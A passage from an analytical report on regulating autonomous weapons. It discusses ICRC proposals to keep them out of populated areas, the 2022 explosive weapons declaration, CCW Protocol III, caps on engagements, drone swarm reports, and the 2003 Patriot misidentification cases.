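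An onboard check would have to recognise people through fog and trees. It could not see the drivers inside traders' vans, and the weapon might mistake the vans for part of the convoy, a misclassification the scenario lists among the main risks. Alpha can't guard a valley that Beta controls, and a warning that morning would alert the convoy. An earlier notice to avoid the pass at night might reduce the traffic, though isolated communities would still need their goods.

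A short search looks more promising, because Alpha knows which road the convoy is on and which way it is heading. At an assumed 30 kilometres per hour, the trucks cover 5 kilometres in 10 minutes, so the search would only need to cover a narrow strip along that stretch. The scenario includes no figure for civilian traffic, but at the model's rate of one arrival every two hours, there is an 8% chance that somebody enters in 10 minutes, assuming the strip was empty at the start. Nobody can confirm that the hidden section was empty, and traffic may increase as it gets light.

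Delaying activation would normally give Alpha time to look again, but here it would let the convoy reach the upper pass, where Alpha no longer could. The safest way to use an autonomous weapon is probably to activate it while the trucks are still in the lower pass, after a fresh check of the road, with its boundary and timer set so it cannot follow them into the upper pass. Alpha would have to accept that some or all of the trucks might escape.

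Persi Paoli and colleagues also raise the possibility of attacking the road instead of the vehicles on it. Under Article 57(3), an attacker who can choose between several military objectives offering a similar advantage must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. If a stretch of the road qualifies as a military objective, a person could pick the exact spot, watch it until nobody was near and strike it before the convoy arrived, without a weapon that selects its own target. Whether this would be better depends on how quickly Beta could repair the road or find a way round it, and on how long the villages beyond the pass could manage without the road.

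## Should autonomous weapons be kept out of populated areas?

Warnings, guards and short searches are ways to manage the chance that a civilian enters the search area. The ICRC would prefer that armies use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. In 2021 it gave this as one example of a suitable limit, introduced by "such as". By December 2025 it had replaced "such as" with "namely", which made the absence of civilians and civilian objects the limit itself.

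The ICRC proposed a softer version in between. Its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, sent in March 2024 to show how a treaty might read, calls for limits on the place, time and situation of use, "including to avoid concentrations of civilians or civilian objects". This is close to a ban on use in towns, but the 2025 wording goes much further. One occupied farmhouse would rule out a search of the ridge under the 2025 wording, but would not count as a concentration under the 2024 wording. The houses in an evacuated town are still civilian objects, so both ICRC versions would keep autonomous weapons out, while a rule that protected only places where people currently live might let them in.

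Taken literally, the 2025 wording would exclude almost all land, because the law treats every object that is not a military objective as civilian, including wells, fences and olive groves. The ICRC presumably means objects that a strike could damage, since its stated aim is to keep civilians and their property away from the effects of strikes. Even under that reading, a strike could damage a fence almost anywhere in the search area if nobody knows where the target is. A treaty would therefore have to specify whether the exclusion covers objects such as fences.

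The legal argument for keeping autonomous weapons out of populated areas is that the commander would not have to weigh civilian harm against military gain, which she can't do well for a strike whose time and place she doesn't know. If no civilian or civilian object is within reach, any definite military gain is enough to satisfy proportionality, so her judgement still holds if the target turns out to matter less than she thought. The ICRC considers the comparison especially hard in cities, where soldiers and civilians mix and damage to one installation can cut off water or power far away. The law counts such indirect harm, however distant, if an attacker could reasonably foresee it.

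The ICRC's proposed rule would permit no expected civilian harm, whereas existing law permits harm that is not excessive. The case for the rule is ethical as well as legal. The ICRC (2021) quotes Boulanin and colleagues' view that ethical concerns about these weapons appear greater where civilians face incidental risks. But the proposal has made little progress among states. The GGE's draft of December 2025 left it out, and neither of the paragraphs on targets that the ICRC (2026) asked the group to add in August would have required civilians to be absent.

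### From the sea bed to the city

The table compares the ICRC's 2025 wording with a ban that covers only populated areas.

| Setting | Who or what may be there | How well can the user check? | If civilians must be absent | If only populated areas are off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under water | Cables, pipelines, a few civilian submersibles | Well for cables and pipelines on charts | Usually allowed | Allowed |
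| Open sea | Merchant ships, ferries, fishing boats | Fairly well, though small boats may not transmit their identity | Allowed away from shipping | Allowed |
| Airspace | Airliners and light aircraft, with people below | Well for airliners, less well for light aircraft | Allowed in closed airspace over empty ground | Depends on whether the ground below counts |
| Desert | Herders, lorries, oil installations | Well by day, except inside tents and vehicles | Often allowed | Allowed away from settlements and camps |
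| Front line with residents | People who stayed behind, often in cellars | Badly | Forbidden | Unclear if only a few remain |
| City | Residents, homes, hospitals, water and power systems | Well enough to know that it isn't empty | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The two rules differ most at the front line. Suppose 12 of a village's 400 residents have refused to leave. A rule that requires civilians to be absent plainly prohibits an autonomous search there. Under a rule that covers only populated areas, a commander could argue that 12 people in a ruined village are no longer a population, and the other side could answer that people still live there.

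The number of civilians and the amount of civilian property also vary widely within the sea and the desert. A strait can be crowded with civilian ships, and a desert oil field is full of civilian property. A treaty that listed "sea" and "desert" as permitted settings would therefore leave much of the danger unaddressed. An interceptor may also destroy a missile in the air, well away from any aircraft, and still drop burning fragments on a suburb.

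### What 90 states have promised about explosive weapons

States have already agreed on a text about explosive weapons in populated areas, though it doesn't mention autonomy and has no legal force. The *Political Declaration on Strengthening the Protection of Civilians from the Humanitarian Consequences* of explosive weapons opened for endorsement in Dublin in November 2022. Campaigners had pressed for it by citing a figure of 90% for the share of victims who are civilians when armies and armed groups use explosive weapons in populated areas. The figure appears in INEW's *Political Declaration on the Use of Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* (2024), a guide from an international network of non-governmental organisations.

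The central promise, in paragraph 3.3, is that endorsing states will ensure their armed forces have rules for sparing civilians. These include "restricting or refraining, as appropriate," from using explosive weapons in populated areas when the forces may expect this to harm civilians or civilian objects. "As appropriate" lets each state decide when to restrict and when to refrain. According to another paragraph, there is no general prohibition on explosive weapons. States also promise to consider foreseeable indirect effects when they plan attacks, to assess the damage "to the degree feasible", and to share data on civilian harm "where feasible and appropriate".

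Eighty-three states endorsed the declaration at the start. The first follow-up conference, in Oslo in April 2024, reviewed what states had done. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, reported that Honduras and Thailand brought the number of endorsers to 90 around the time of the second, in San José in November 2025, and that Mozambique announced there that it intended to join. SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons* gives the same total. The United States, Britain, France and Türkiye have endorsed the declaration, but Russia and Israel have not. UNIDIR reports that in San José the three coordinating countries, Costa Rica, Ireland and Norway, recommended better data on indirect effects.

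Changes in military policy have been modest. Boillot (2025), in *An Assessment of Implementation of the Political Declaration on Explosive Weapons*, drew mainly on a survey that 32 of the 89 endorsers at the time had answered. Most were still reviewing their rules or pointed to rules they already had. The United States regarded the declaration as reflected in its existing practice, and Japan saw no need for further review. A few states reported something more definite:

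- Switzerland pledged not to use explosive weapons with wide-area effects in populated areas unless it takes sufficient measures to reduce those effects, and changed its regulations for the 81-millimetre mortar.
- Bosnia and Herzegovina's armed forces restricted heavy explosive munitions in urban areas.
- The Netherlands no longer uses unguided aerial bombs.
- Finland gave, as an example of how its rules of engagement limit civilian harm, that they permit observed but not unobserved fire.

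Boillot found limited concrete change, although she works for Article 36, which campaigned for the declaration and would have hoped for more. The survey probably overstates how much the endorsing states have done, since states with nothing to report had less reason to reply, and some of the policies are secret.

The casualty figures don't show an effect either. The Explosive Weapons Monitor, INEW's research project, counted more than 22,600 civilians killed by explosive weapons in 2025. That was 21% fewer than in 2024, but the Monitor says the fall was largely due to ceasefires in Palestine and Lebanon. It attributed civilian harm to the forces of eight states that had endorsed the declaration, including the United States and Türkiye, up from five the year before. These figures don't prove that the declaration failed, because nobody knows what those eight states would have done without it,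 and Israel, which never endorsed it, accounted for 56% of the recorded deaths.

### Does the declaration cover a small armed drone?

A loitering munition carries an explosive charge, so the declaration applies to it whether a person or software picks the target. The declaration does not cover a robot with a machine gun, however many people it endangers. It sets no minimum size of charge, but it links the risk to a weapon's explosive power, its accuracy and the number of munitions. By those standards, one small, accurate drone seems to pose fairly little risk.

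Most states' policies, and much of the campaigning, concern larger weapons. The *ICRC-IFRC joint statement to the second conference on the Political Declaration* (2025) refers to "heavy explosive weapons" in cities. Switzerland's policy concerns wide-area effects, which armies usually judge by the size of the blast, the scatter of the shells or the number fired together. A munition that is dangerous within 5 metres endangers about 80 square metres of street. But if it may choose a vehicle anywhere in a district of 2 square kilometres, its user has exposed every similar vehicle in the district to attack. An officer who looked only at the size of the blast would approve the munition, though in one respect its user knows less than a gunner does about where the explosion will be.

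Finland's distinction between observed and unobserved fire fits autonomous weapons better. Using a munition that searches for targets without a radio link resembles unobserved fire, whatever the size of its charge. The Finnish army may not read its rule this way, but a state that wanted to apply the declaration to autonomous weapons could start with this distinction.

The declaration also omits most of what matters about an autonomous search, including search time, the size of the area, target profiles and a person's ability to stop the attack. It doesn't define "populated area". Its follow-up meetings may identify "any relevant additional measures" and discuss "emerging concepts and terminology", so endorsers could address autonomous weapons there without Russia's consent, but the result would still be a promise qualified by "as appropriate".

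### A binding rule about place

CCW Protocol III, adopted in 1980, shows that states can write a firmer rule. It forbids attacks with air-delivered incendiary weapons on any military objective within a concentration of civilians "in all circumstances", so a pilot may not drop napalm on a barracks in an inhabited town even if the barracks is valuable and the expected civilian harm is small. As with the ICRC's proposal, the commander doesn't have to weigh one against the other. The protocol allows attacks with incendiary weapons that aren't air-delivered if the target is clearly separate from the concentration of civilians and the attacker takes all feasible precautions.

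The protocol also defines a concentration of civilians, which the 2022 declaration does not. The concentration may be permanent or temporary, and the protocol's examples are inhabited parts of cities, inhabited towns and villages, camps, columns of refugees or evacuees, and groups of nomads. The ICRC cites the protocol as a source for its softer 2024 wording.

Protocol III's definition by example works better than a threshold of population density, because density depends on the area measured. A village of 200 people on a tenth of a square kilometre has 2,000 people per square kilometre, but the figure falls to 10 when averaged over a search area of 20 square kilometres. The examples in Protocol III avoid this problem, and they also cover columns of refugees, which maps don't show. People could still dispute whether they cover a factory estate at night or a village with 12 residents.

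Protocol III has weaknesses that a rule on autonomous weapons could repeat. It covers only munitions "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people, so armies can argue that it excludes white phosphorus shells, which cause severe burns but were designed to produce smoke. Autonomous weapons raise a similar problem because the same munition may be able to work with or without an operator. The ICRC's 2024 submission suggests that states could exempt such a weapon when a person chooses the target. That is reasonable, but whether a strike in a town was lawful could then depend on a software setting that nobody outside the army can see.

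Amended Protocol II to the CCW restricts booby-traps in towns and villages, but only where ground forces are not fighting and do not appear about to fight. If states copied that exception for autonomous weapons, the weapons could enter a town once fighting reached it, even though many residents might still be there.

When the United States joined Protocol III in 2009, it reserved the right to use incendiary weapons in concentrations of civilians if it judged that they would cause fewer casualties or less collateral damage than other weapons. Some governments already make the same argument for autonomous weapons.

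### The case for allowing them in

One objection to keeping autonomous weapons out of towns is that the rule would exclude them from many of the places where armies fight. This part of the objection has solid evidence behind it. Most current wars take place among civilians, and the Explosive Weapons Monitor recorded harm to civilians or civilian infrastructure in at least 65 countries, territories and maritime locations in 2025. The enemy might also move its tanks into towns to protect them from autonomous weapons.

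The ICRC replies partly that armies already keep most autonomous weapons out of populated areas, which makes the rule less radical, though it also sees this practice loosening. As with the restriction on target types, an operator could still find and attack enemy tanks there unless jamming cut the link. Nobody seems to have measured how much the rule would encourage armies to hide in towns. They already have that incentive, because every rule that protects civilians also gives some cover to forces near them, and the 2022 declaration condemns those who exploit it.

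A more awkward objection is that some autonomous weapons exist to protect towns. Rocket-defence batteries, and the active protection systems that shoot down missiles just before they hit a tank, are already in service and fall within the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Read literally, the ICRC's 2025 wording would stop an army from running a battery in automatic mode over the city it defends.

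Suppose 100 rockets would each kill 0.1 civilians on average, or 10 in all. If an air-defence battery intercepts 80 of them, the other 20 would kill 2 people on average. If debris from each interception kills another 0.01 people on average, the expected total is 2.8. A ban on autonomous weapons in populated areas would lead to more civilian deaths in a case like this. States could make an exception for supervised defences that engage incoming munitions, and require crews to keep aircraft out of the line of fire. The exception should not cover a munition that searches the streets for the rocket launchers, even if its owner calls that defence.

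### Would a precise drone do less harm than artillery?

Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that one accurate munition with a small charge would hurt fewer people than a barrage. Suppose a commander wants to destroy one armoured vehicle in a town where 500 people per square kilometre are outdoors. Ten shells, each dangerous within 25 metres, would endanger about 10 civilians if the danger areas don't overlap. A single loitering munition, dangerous within 5 metres, would endanger 0.04 bystanders on average, plus 2 people inside the vehicle if it attacks a civilian vehicle by mistake.

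The earlier target profile accepts 90% of armoured vehicles and 5% of civilian ones. In an area with 10 armoured vehicles and 90 civilian ones, munitions using this profile hit one civilian vehicle for every two armoured ones, so destroying one armoured vehicle endangers about 1 civilian, a tenth as many as the barrage does. With 990 civilian vehicles in the area, the munitions hit 5.5 of them for each armoured one, so destroying one armoured vehicle endangers about 11 civilians, slightly more than the barrage does. But a busier town would probably also have more people on foot, which would increase the number the barrage endangers, so the barrage could still be the more dangerous of the two.

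A barrage may also be the wrong comparison, because the commander's alternative could be a drone pilot or waiting. A drone pilot who chose the wrong vehicle once in 50 strikes would endanger fewer than 0.1 civilians for each armoured vehicle destroyed. If a pilot can carry out the attack, the duty of precautions favours using one. If jamming rules out a pilot and the expected harm would make a barrage unlawful, the commander would otherwise have to wait, so using the autonomous munition adds to the danger to civilians. Cheap munitions may also lead to more attacks.

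The evidence for the argument is indirect. Smaller charges endanger fewer bystanders, other things being equal. But Explosive Weapons Monitor's *From commitment to practice* uses cases involving endorsing states to argue that even precision-guided weapons cause severe civilian casualties, because of blast, fragments and the circumstances of the strike. A report by the UN Secretary-General (United Nations, 2026) called the growing use of drones to deliver explosives in urban areas "a worrying trend". It put civilian deaths in Ukraine in 2025 at more than 2,500, with 12,000 injured, a rise of 31% on 2024. Those totals include missiles and bombs, and people piloted many of the drones, so they don't show how well software would choose targets. They are evidence against the idea that accurate weapons make urban war safe for civilians.

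The argument lacks a comparison of civilian casualties from autonomous and other weapons against similar targets in similar places. Russia's delegate offered none when he made the argument in September. For now, the claim that autonomous weapons would spare civilians in towns rests on assumptions about software and about what armies would otherwise do. The opposite claim, that they would always do more harm, is also an assumption, but the ICRC's case doesn't depend on it. The ICRC argues that a commander cannot judge a strike among civilians beforehand without knowing its details, which could be true even if the average strike did less damage.

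### Who says the area is empty?

Under existing law, the attacker decides whether civilians are present, based on the information reasonably available. Military staff might use aerial images, heat sensors, mobile-phone activity, evacuation records and reports from residents or aid workers, but each of these can be misleading. People in cellars don't show up on cameras, residents switch off their phones or lose the network, and an evacuation order doesn't show who actually left.

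It is much harder to show that an area is empty than that a single house is. Suppose that after an evacuation each of 40 houses still has a 10% chance of being occupied, and that a surveillance flight detects the occupants of an occupied house 70% of the time. If the flight finds nobody, the chance that any one house is occupied falls to about 3%, but the chance that at least one of the 40 is occupied is still 73%. Staff who concluded from this flight that the area was empty would probably be wrong, even if they honestly reported seeing no one. Two more flights with the same result would lower the chance to 11%, if each had an independent chance of detecting people. But all three flights would miss somebody who stayed in a cellar all day.

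Additional Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it contains no presumption that an area has people in it. A treaty could add one. The commander would then need positive evidence that civilians had left, not just a lack of sightings. An officer who is not responsible for the attack could decide whether the area is empty, because a commander who wants to use a weapon has a reason to conclude that it is. The army could keep the images and reports behind the decision for later investigators. Finland already keeps detailed logs of its artillery fire, partly for accountability.

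A ban on use in towns is easier to apply and to check than a rule that no civilians be present. Staff can draw the built-up areas on a map and program the munition to stay out of them, as far as its navigation is reliable, and an investigator can later use a satellite image to see whether a strike fell inside the line. The munition has no comparable setting for the absence of civilians. But the map will not show a column of refugees or a family in a farmhouse outside the line. States could use both rules, with a fixed exclusion around inhabited places and, everywhere else, a duty to establish that no civilians are present. The commander in the air-defence radar example could program the munition to avoid the two villages in a few minutes, but she would still have to find out whether anyone was living on the ridge.

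## Does a cap on the number of engagements limit the harm?

A cap on the number of engagements directly limits the number of mistaken strikes, even if the software misidentifies targets or the munition's map or positioning is wrong. If a commander activates four single-use munitions, they can carry out at most four strikes, even if all four hit tractors that the software mistook for tanks. A limit on target type would fail in that case. Time limits and geographic boundaries can still work when target recognition fails, but they don't directly limit the number of strikes, and boundaries also depend on accurate maps and positioning. A cap doesn't limit the number of victims, because one strike on a crowded bus may kill more people than ten strikes on parked lorries.

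### What to count

An army could cap the number of strikes per weapon, the number of strikes that follow from one decision to activate, or the number of weapons that one commander has active at once. The draft clause that states dropped in September mentioned only the number of engagements that autonomous weapons "can undertake autonomously", which could mean any of these.

A cap on engagements per weapon does little by itself to limit the harm from loitering munitions, because each one destroys itself in its first strike. An army could set the cap at one and still release 500 munitions. The cap matters mainly for weapons that can strike repeatedly, such as a gun or a drone that carries several missiles.

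A cap per activation decision limits the total number of strikes by all the munitions a commander releases at once. If the cap is 20, she has to decide again before the twenty-first strike. But if deciding again only means pressing a button, she could release 500 munitions in 25 batches within a few minutes. For the cap to limit the harm, somebody has to look at what the first batch hit before she releases the next.

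A cap on the number of weapons active at once limits how many can go wrong before anyone reacts. It doesn't limit the total, since the commander can replace each munition as it strikes, so it works best together with a cap on engagements per decision. Even with both caps, 25 commanders could each have 20 munitions in the air, and if all the munitions run the same software, one fault could affect all 500.

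### Five hundred munitions and one fault

Suppose an army releases 500 single-use munitions. Each strikes something and has a 2% chance of striking the wrong thing. If the errors are independent, the army should expect 10 mistaken strikes, and the chance of more than 20 is about 0.1%.

Now suppose all the errors come from a shared fault, such as a target library that misidentifies one kind of civilian vehicle in certain weather. Then there is a 98% chance that no munition strikes the wrong thing and a 2% chance that all 500 do. The average is still 10 wrong strikes. Testing one munition at a time, each in different conditions, would show the same 2% error rate in both cases.

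The table shows what a cap per decision would do, assuming that a review after each batch always detects a shared fault and that the army continues after isolated errors.

| Strikes allowed before a review | Average wrongful strikes, independent errors | Average wrongful strikes, shared fault | Worst case, shared fault | Reviews between batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10 | 10 | 500 | 0 |
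| 100 | 10 | 2 | 100 | 4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.4 | 20 | 24 |

The cap doesn't reduce independent errors if the army eventually releases all 500 munitions. Better recognition or a smaller search area would do more to reduce those. The cap is very effective against a shared fault, but only if the reviews are good at detecting it. If each review has an even chance of detecting the fault, a cap of 20 allows about 40 wrongful strikes on average once the fault appears. A radar-homing munition without a camera leaves no picture of what it hit, so another aircraft may have to go and look. Twenty-four reviews of 10 minutes each would also add four hours to the operation, which would give radar crews plenty of time to move.

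Real weapons fall between these extremes, and nobody can say in advance exactly where. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for an American think tank, gives an example of a shared fault. Eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line. The crossing was foreseeable, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to it. Scharre cites industry figures of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code even after rigorous testing. At that rate, a weapon with a million lines would contain 100 to 500 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but every copy of the weapon would contain the same errors.

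An enemy can also use one weakness to cause many failures, because a decoy or hacking method that works against one munition will probably work against the others. Scharre contrasts this with people, who make mistakes but are very unlikely to make the same mistake thousands of times at once.

A shared fault can do more harm when an army buys weapons in large numbers. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of one competition. These drones aren't necessarily autonomous. Buying from several suppliers gives more variety than buying from one, but different drones can run the same software. Lockheed Martin, for example, advertises that the autonomy software behind its interceptor swarm isn't tied to a single airframe. An army that wanted to limit shared faults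 would therefore have to count weapons by their recognition software as well as by their model.

### The damage before somebody regains control

Scharre measures the danger of an autonomous weapon by its "damage potential", the damage it could do before a person can correct or stop it. This depends on how destructive the weapon is, where it operates, how fast it strikes, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people take to react. He argues that armies must also add up the damage potential of all weapons of one type operating at the same time.

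Suppose *n* weapons are active, each can carry out *m* strikes at a rate of *r* per hour, and people need *τ* hours to stop them. In the worst case, the number of wrongful strikes is about *n* times the smaller of *m* and *rτ*. Ten drones that each carry six missiles and strike every ten minutes could make 30 wrongful strikes if people need half an hour to stop them. If people need two hours, the drones could make 60 wrongful strikes before running out of missiles. A cap of ten strikes for the whole group would limit the number to ten in either case.

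People may take a long time to react to a fault, because they have to notice and understand it before they can correct it. Scharre uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant as a warning. The operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. A cap stops the weapon after a set number of engagements, even if nobody has understood the problem by then.

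Scharre compares four radar-hunting weapons that might all use the same sensor and software. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, so a faulty one has little chance to find anything else. A Harpy has far longer to find a wrong target, but it can strike only one. A hypothetical reusable drone that asked a person to approve each target could also hit a wrong target, but the operator could then refuse further strikes. The same drone without that approval could keep hitting wrong targets until it had no missiles left. A cap per weapon makes the most difference for this last drone.

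The army can stop launching HARM and Harpy once it discovers a fault, but it may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air. A cap on the number active at once limits how many strikes they could still carry out.

Scharre argues from examples and reasoning, without failure rates for autonomous weapons, and two of the four weapons he considers were hypothetical. He accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but he worries that its rare failures could be much larger. A cap is a sensible response because an army could keep the lower failure rate while limiting the harm a failure could do.

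Armies also have a selfish reason to want such a limit. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* notes that autonomous weapons could kill friendly troops faster than people could intervene, which gives armies an incentive to keep people involved in the decision as a safeguard.

### Defences that may need to keep firing

A low cap could be disastrous for a ship's gun or an air-defence battery. Suppose ten missiles will reach a ship in 50 seconds. The gun needs 5 seconds to destroy each one, and the crew need 10 seconds to review what it has done and decide whether it may continue. Without review, the gun destroys all ten. If it must wait for a new decision after every five engagements, it destroys eight. If it must wait after every engagement, it destroys only four, and six missiles hit the ship.

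A cap that nobody could renew would be worse still, because an enemy could use it up with cheap drones and then send missiles. The number of interceptors in a missile battery's launchers already acts as a cap. Reloading takes people and time, so it is a natural moment for a review, though perhaps a bad one if the attack is still going on.

The crew could avoid the pause by renewing the permission before it runs out. With a cap of ten, an officer might check the results after the fifth engagement and authorise ten more while the gun keeps firing. If she did nothing, the gun would stop after the tenth, which protects against a faulty gun that nobody is watching. But in a long attack, she could start renewing the permission out of habit. Scharre similarly argues that approvals work as a safeguard only if the operator has enough information to make a real decision.

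Crews could also set different caps for different kinds of object. They might let the gun engage any number of small objects that approach at missile speed, but require a new decision after one strike on anything slow enough to be an aircraft. The cap would be strictest where a mistake is most likely to kill many civilians. But the gun would be less useful against slow attack drones, which are now the weapons most likely to arrive in large numbers.

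A pause is usually less serious in an offensive search. The air force hunting four radars may lose an opportunity if it waits ten minutes, but the wait does not bring its own base under attack. A single cap for all autonomous weapons would therefore be either too low for defences or too high for munitions that search for targets.

### Mass launches and swarms

The largest drone attacks of 2026 are poor evidence about autonomy. ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026) reports Russia's claim that it shot down 1,336 drones in one night in mid-November. Moscow's mayor said about 600 headed for the city. Nobody outside the Russian government can verify Russia's total, which also leaves out any drones that got through. The previous record was 1,254 on 29 October, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine unleashes record drone barrage on Russia,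 damages Crimea bridge*. In June, Associated Press' *Ukraine unleashes one of its heaviest drone bombardments of Russia* (2026) reported 660 drones in what was apparently one of the biggest attacks of the war. The reported size of the largest attacks roughly doubled in five months.

These figures count drones, but a drone can fly a long way by itself without selecting a target. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains that crews load the route of a Shahed-136, an Iranian attack drone, before launch. Military strategists sometimes call a mass launch of such drones a "rudimentary swarm", but a cap on autonomous engagements wouldn't apply even to a thousand of them if people had already chosen where each one would strike. The reports on Ukraine's attacks don't explain how its drones were guided.

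Short-range drones are even more numerous. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Ukraine used more than 200,000 a month on average in 2025, up from about 10,000 in 2024. Ukraine's forces created specialised jobs for drone operators, which suggests that people still piloted a large share of the drones.

The best public evidence of armed drones coordinating in combat involves much smaller groups. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. An officer said his unit had used it more than a hundred times in a year, usually with three drones and sometimes with as many as eight. Tests had involved up to 25 drones. According to The Decoder, in a typical mission one drone maps a route to a Russian position and two others carry explosives. A person marks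 the area to attack, and the drones determine which of them will strike and when.

The drones coordinate and time their attacks autonomously, but they may not choose their targets. If the operator has marked one known trench, the drones only determine how to attack it. They select targets if she has marked a wood and they search it for anything military. The published descriptions fit either case.

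There is a similar doubt about an American demonstration in January 2026. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) describes four small drones at a camp in Florida, one of which led the other three to a column of inflatable tanks. A single operator commanded the armed drones, which struck almost simultaneously. An official did not say whether the drones used AI. In March, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned a larger trial for June, with swarms that would help locate and destroy targets.

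A clearer case of a drone choosing its own target comes from Sweden, but it involved only one drone. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a group of ten Swedish quadcopters, but the demonstration showed them relaying video, not attacking.

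Claims about larger swarms mostly concern tests and plans. *Рои автономных дронов с ИИ способны в ближайшее время стать массовым оружием* (Karpenko, 2026), a Russian state media article relaying The Times, reports that European companies had tested a way for one person to control 18 drones and that American contractors had shown networks of more than 100. *500 Drones in a Shipping Container* (MiGFlug, 2026), a company blog post, says the Pentagon's research agency is seeking proposals for swarms of up to 500. Neither is a strong source, and neither shows that so many drones have selected and struck targets together.

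A cap of 20 strikes per decision would therefore have allowed every combat mission that SAN describes, so armies would give up little by accepting it now. Accepting it would be much harder once they had bought swarms of 500.

Enforcing a cap within a swarm is harder than setting one. NextGenDefense reports that a Pentagon unit requires swarm software to stay within constraints the operator defines, and a cap could be one of them. Suppose the commander sends eight munitions against the four radars with a cap of four strikes. Each munition has to signal the others when it strikes. If jamming cuts their links, either they all carry on, which could break the cap, or they all stop, which could end the attack after one strike. Sending only four munitions avoids the problem, because the commander can enforce the cap by counting them before launch, but it lowers the chance of hitting all four radars.

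### Judging each strike and the total

Proportionality applies to each attack, and the ICRC treats every engagement as an attack, so the law sets no separate limit on the total harm from a series of attacks. Suppose each of 20 strikes would destroy something valuable and kill 0.5 civilians on average. Each strike might be lawful on its own, but the expected total is 10 civilian deaths. A cap of four strikes would reduce the expected deaths before the next decision to 2.

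The ICRC asks for a limit on the number of strikes in a single operation partly because the commander has to judge all of them in advance. With fewer strikes, she has fewer combinations of targets and places to consider. This judgement is harder with complex swarms, whose behaviour can emerge from the way the drones interact. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects if she can predict them only as probabilities. A cap limits the harm such a swarm can do, but she still won't know how it will behave.

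Eleven states, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany, hold that attackers should assess the military advantage from an attack as a whole, not only from its separate parts. The ICRC accepts this only for strikes that belong together, such as those in a concerted attack on an air-defence system. A cap can help define such an attack by fixing how many strikes belong to it. But a commander could abuse the cap by setting it at 50 and then calling all 50 strikes one attack. The strikes need a common purpose that the commander can explain, whatever the cap is.

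The value of each strike can also depend on the strikes before it. Suppose the transport aircraft need only a gap in the radar cover, and destroying two of the four radars would open one. The third strike would be worth much less than the first, so the same expected harm to a family beside the third radar could become excessive. If the commander releases all the munitions at once, she has to allow for this drop in value in advance. If she releases two and then decides again, she can check whether the gap is open and whether she still needs to attack the other radars. But the second decision comes too late to prevent the harm if the first munition dives beside the farmhouse.

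## How have such limits held up in combat?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The inquiries that followed probably provide the fullest public account of a target profile failing in war. A Patriot battery uses radar and software to classify approaching aircraft and missiles, and fires guided missiles to intercept them. These were not strictly autonomous attacks, because the crews still had to decide whether to fire. But the crews relied on the software to identify targets, and the US Army had trained them to trust it.

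### Two aircraft classified as missiles

A Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. A Patriot crew's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for them. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery sent an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

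The battery's main task was to protect ground troops from missiles, and its rules of engagement also let it fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. Its target profile was much wider than these orders, because engineers had written the criteria for anti-radiation missiles to fit the many models available worldwide. A Tornado starting its descent also fitted them. The British board of inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria might have missed an unfamiliar missile, but that risk was probably small if the coalition knew which missiles Iraq had.

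Several other safeguards failed that night:

- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the crew didn't know about it.
- Nobody had loaded the battery with the codes for a second, unencrypted identification system that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace.
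- The Tornado followed the published route home, which planners had drawn up without considering where the Patriots were and where they could fire.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The board found that the Army had trained them to react quickly and engage early, with little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their approval added little protection because they had almost nothing to check the software's classification against.

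US Central Command also investigated and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A Patriot battery commander quoted in FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* said the rules barred crews from engaging an unidentified aircraft flying in an approved corridor. That rule should have protected aircraft with broken identification equipment, but it is little help once the software has classified the aircraft as a missile.

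Much less is public about the second case, in which Lieutenant Nathan White died when a Patriot hit his F/A-18 over Iraq on 2 April. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary didn't explain either failure, although the military took more than 20 months to release the findings, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). Stricter discipline might have saved White but would not have saved the Tornado's crew, because the soldiers who shot them down had followed the rules.

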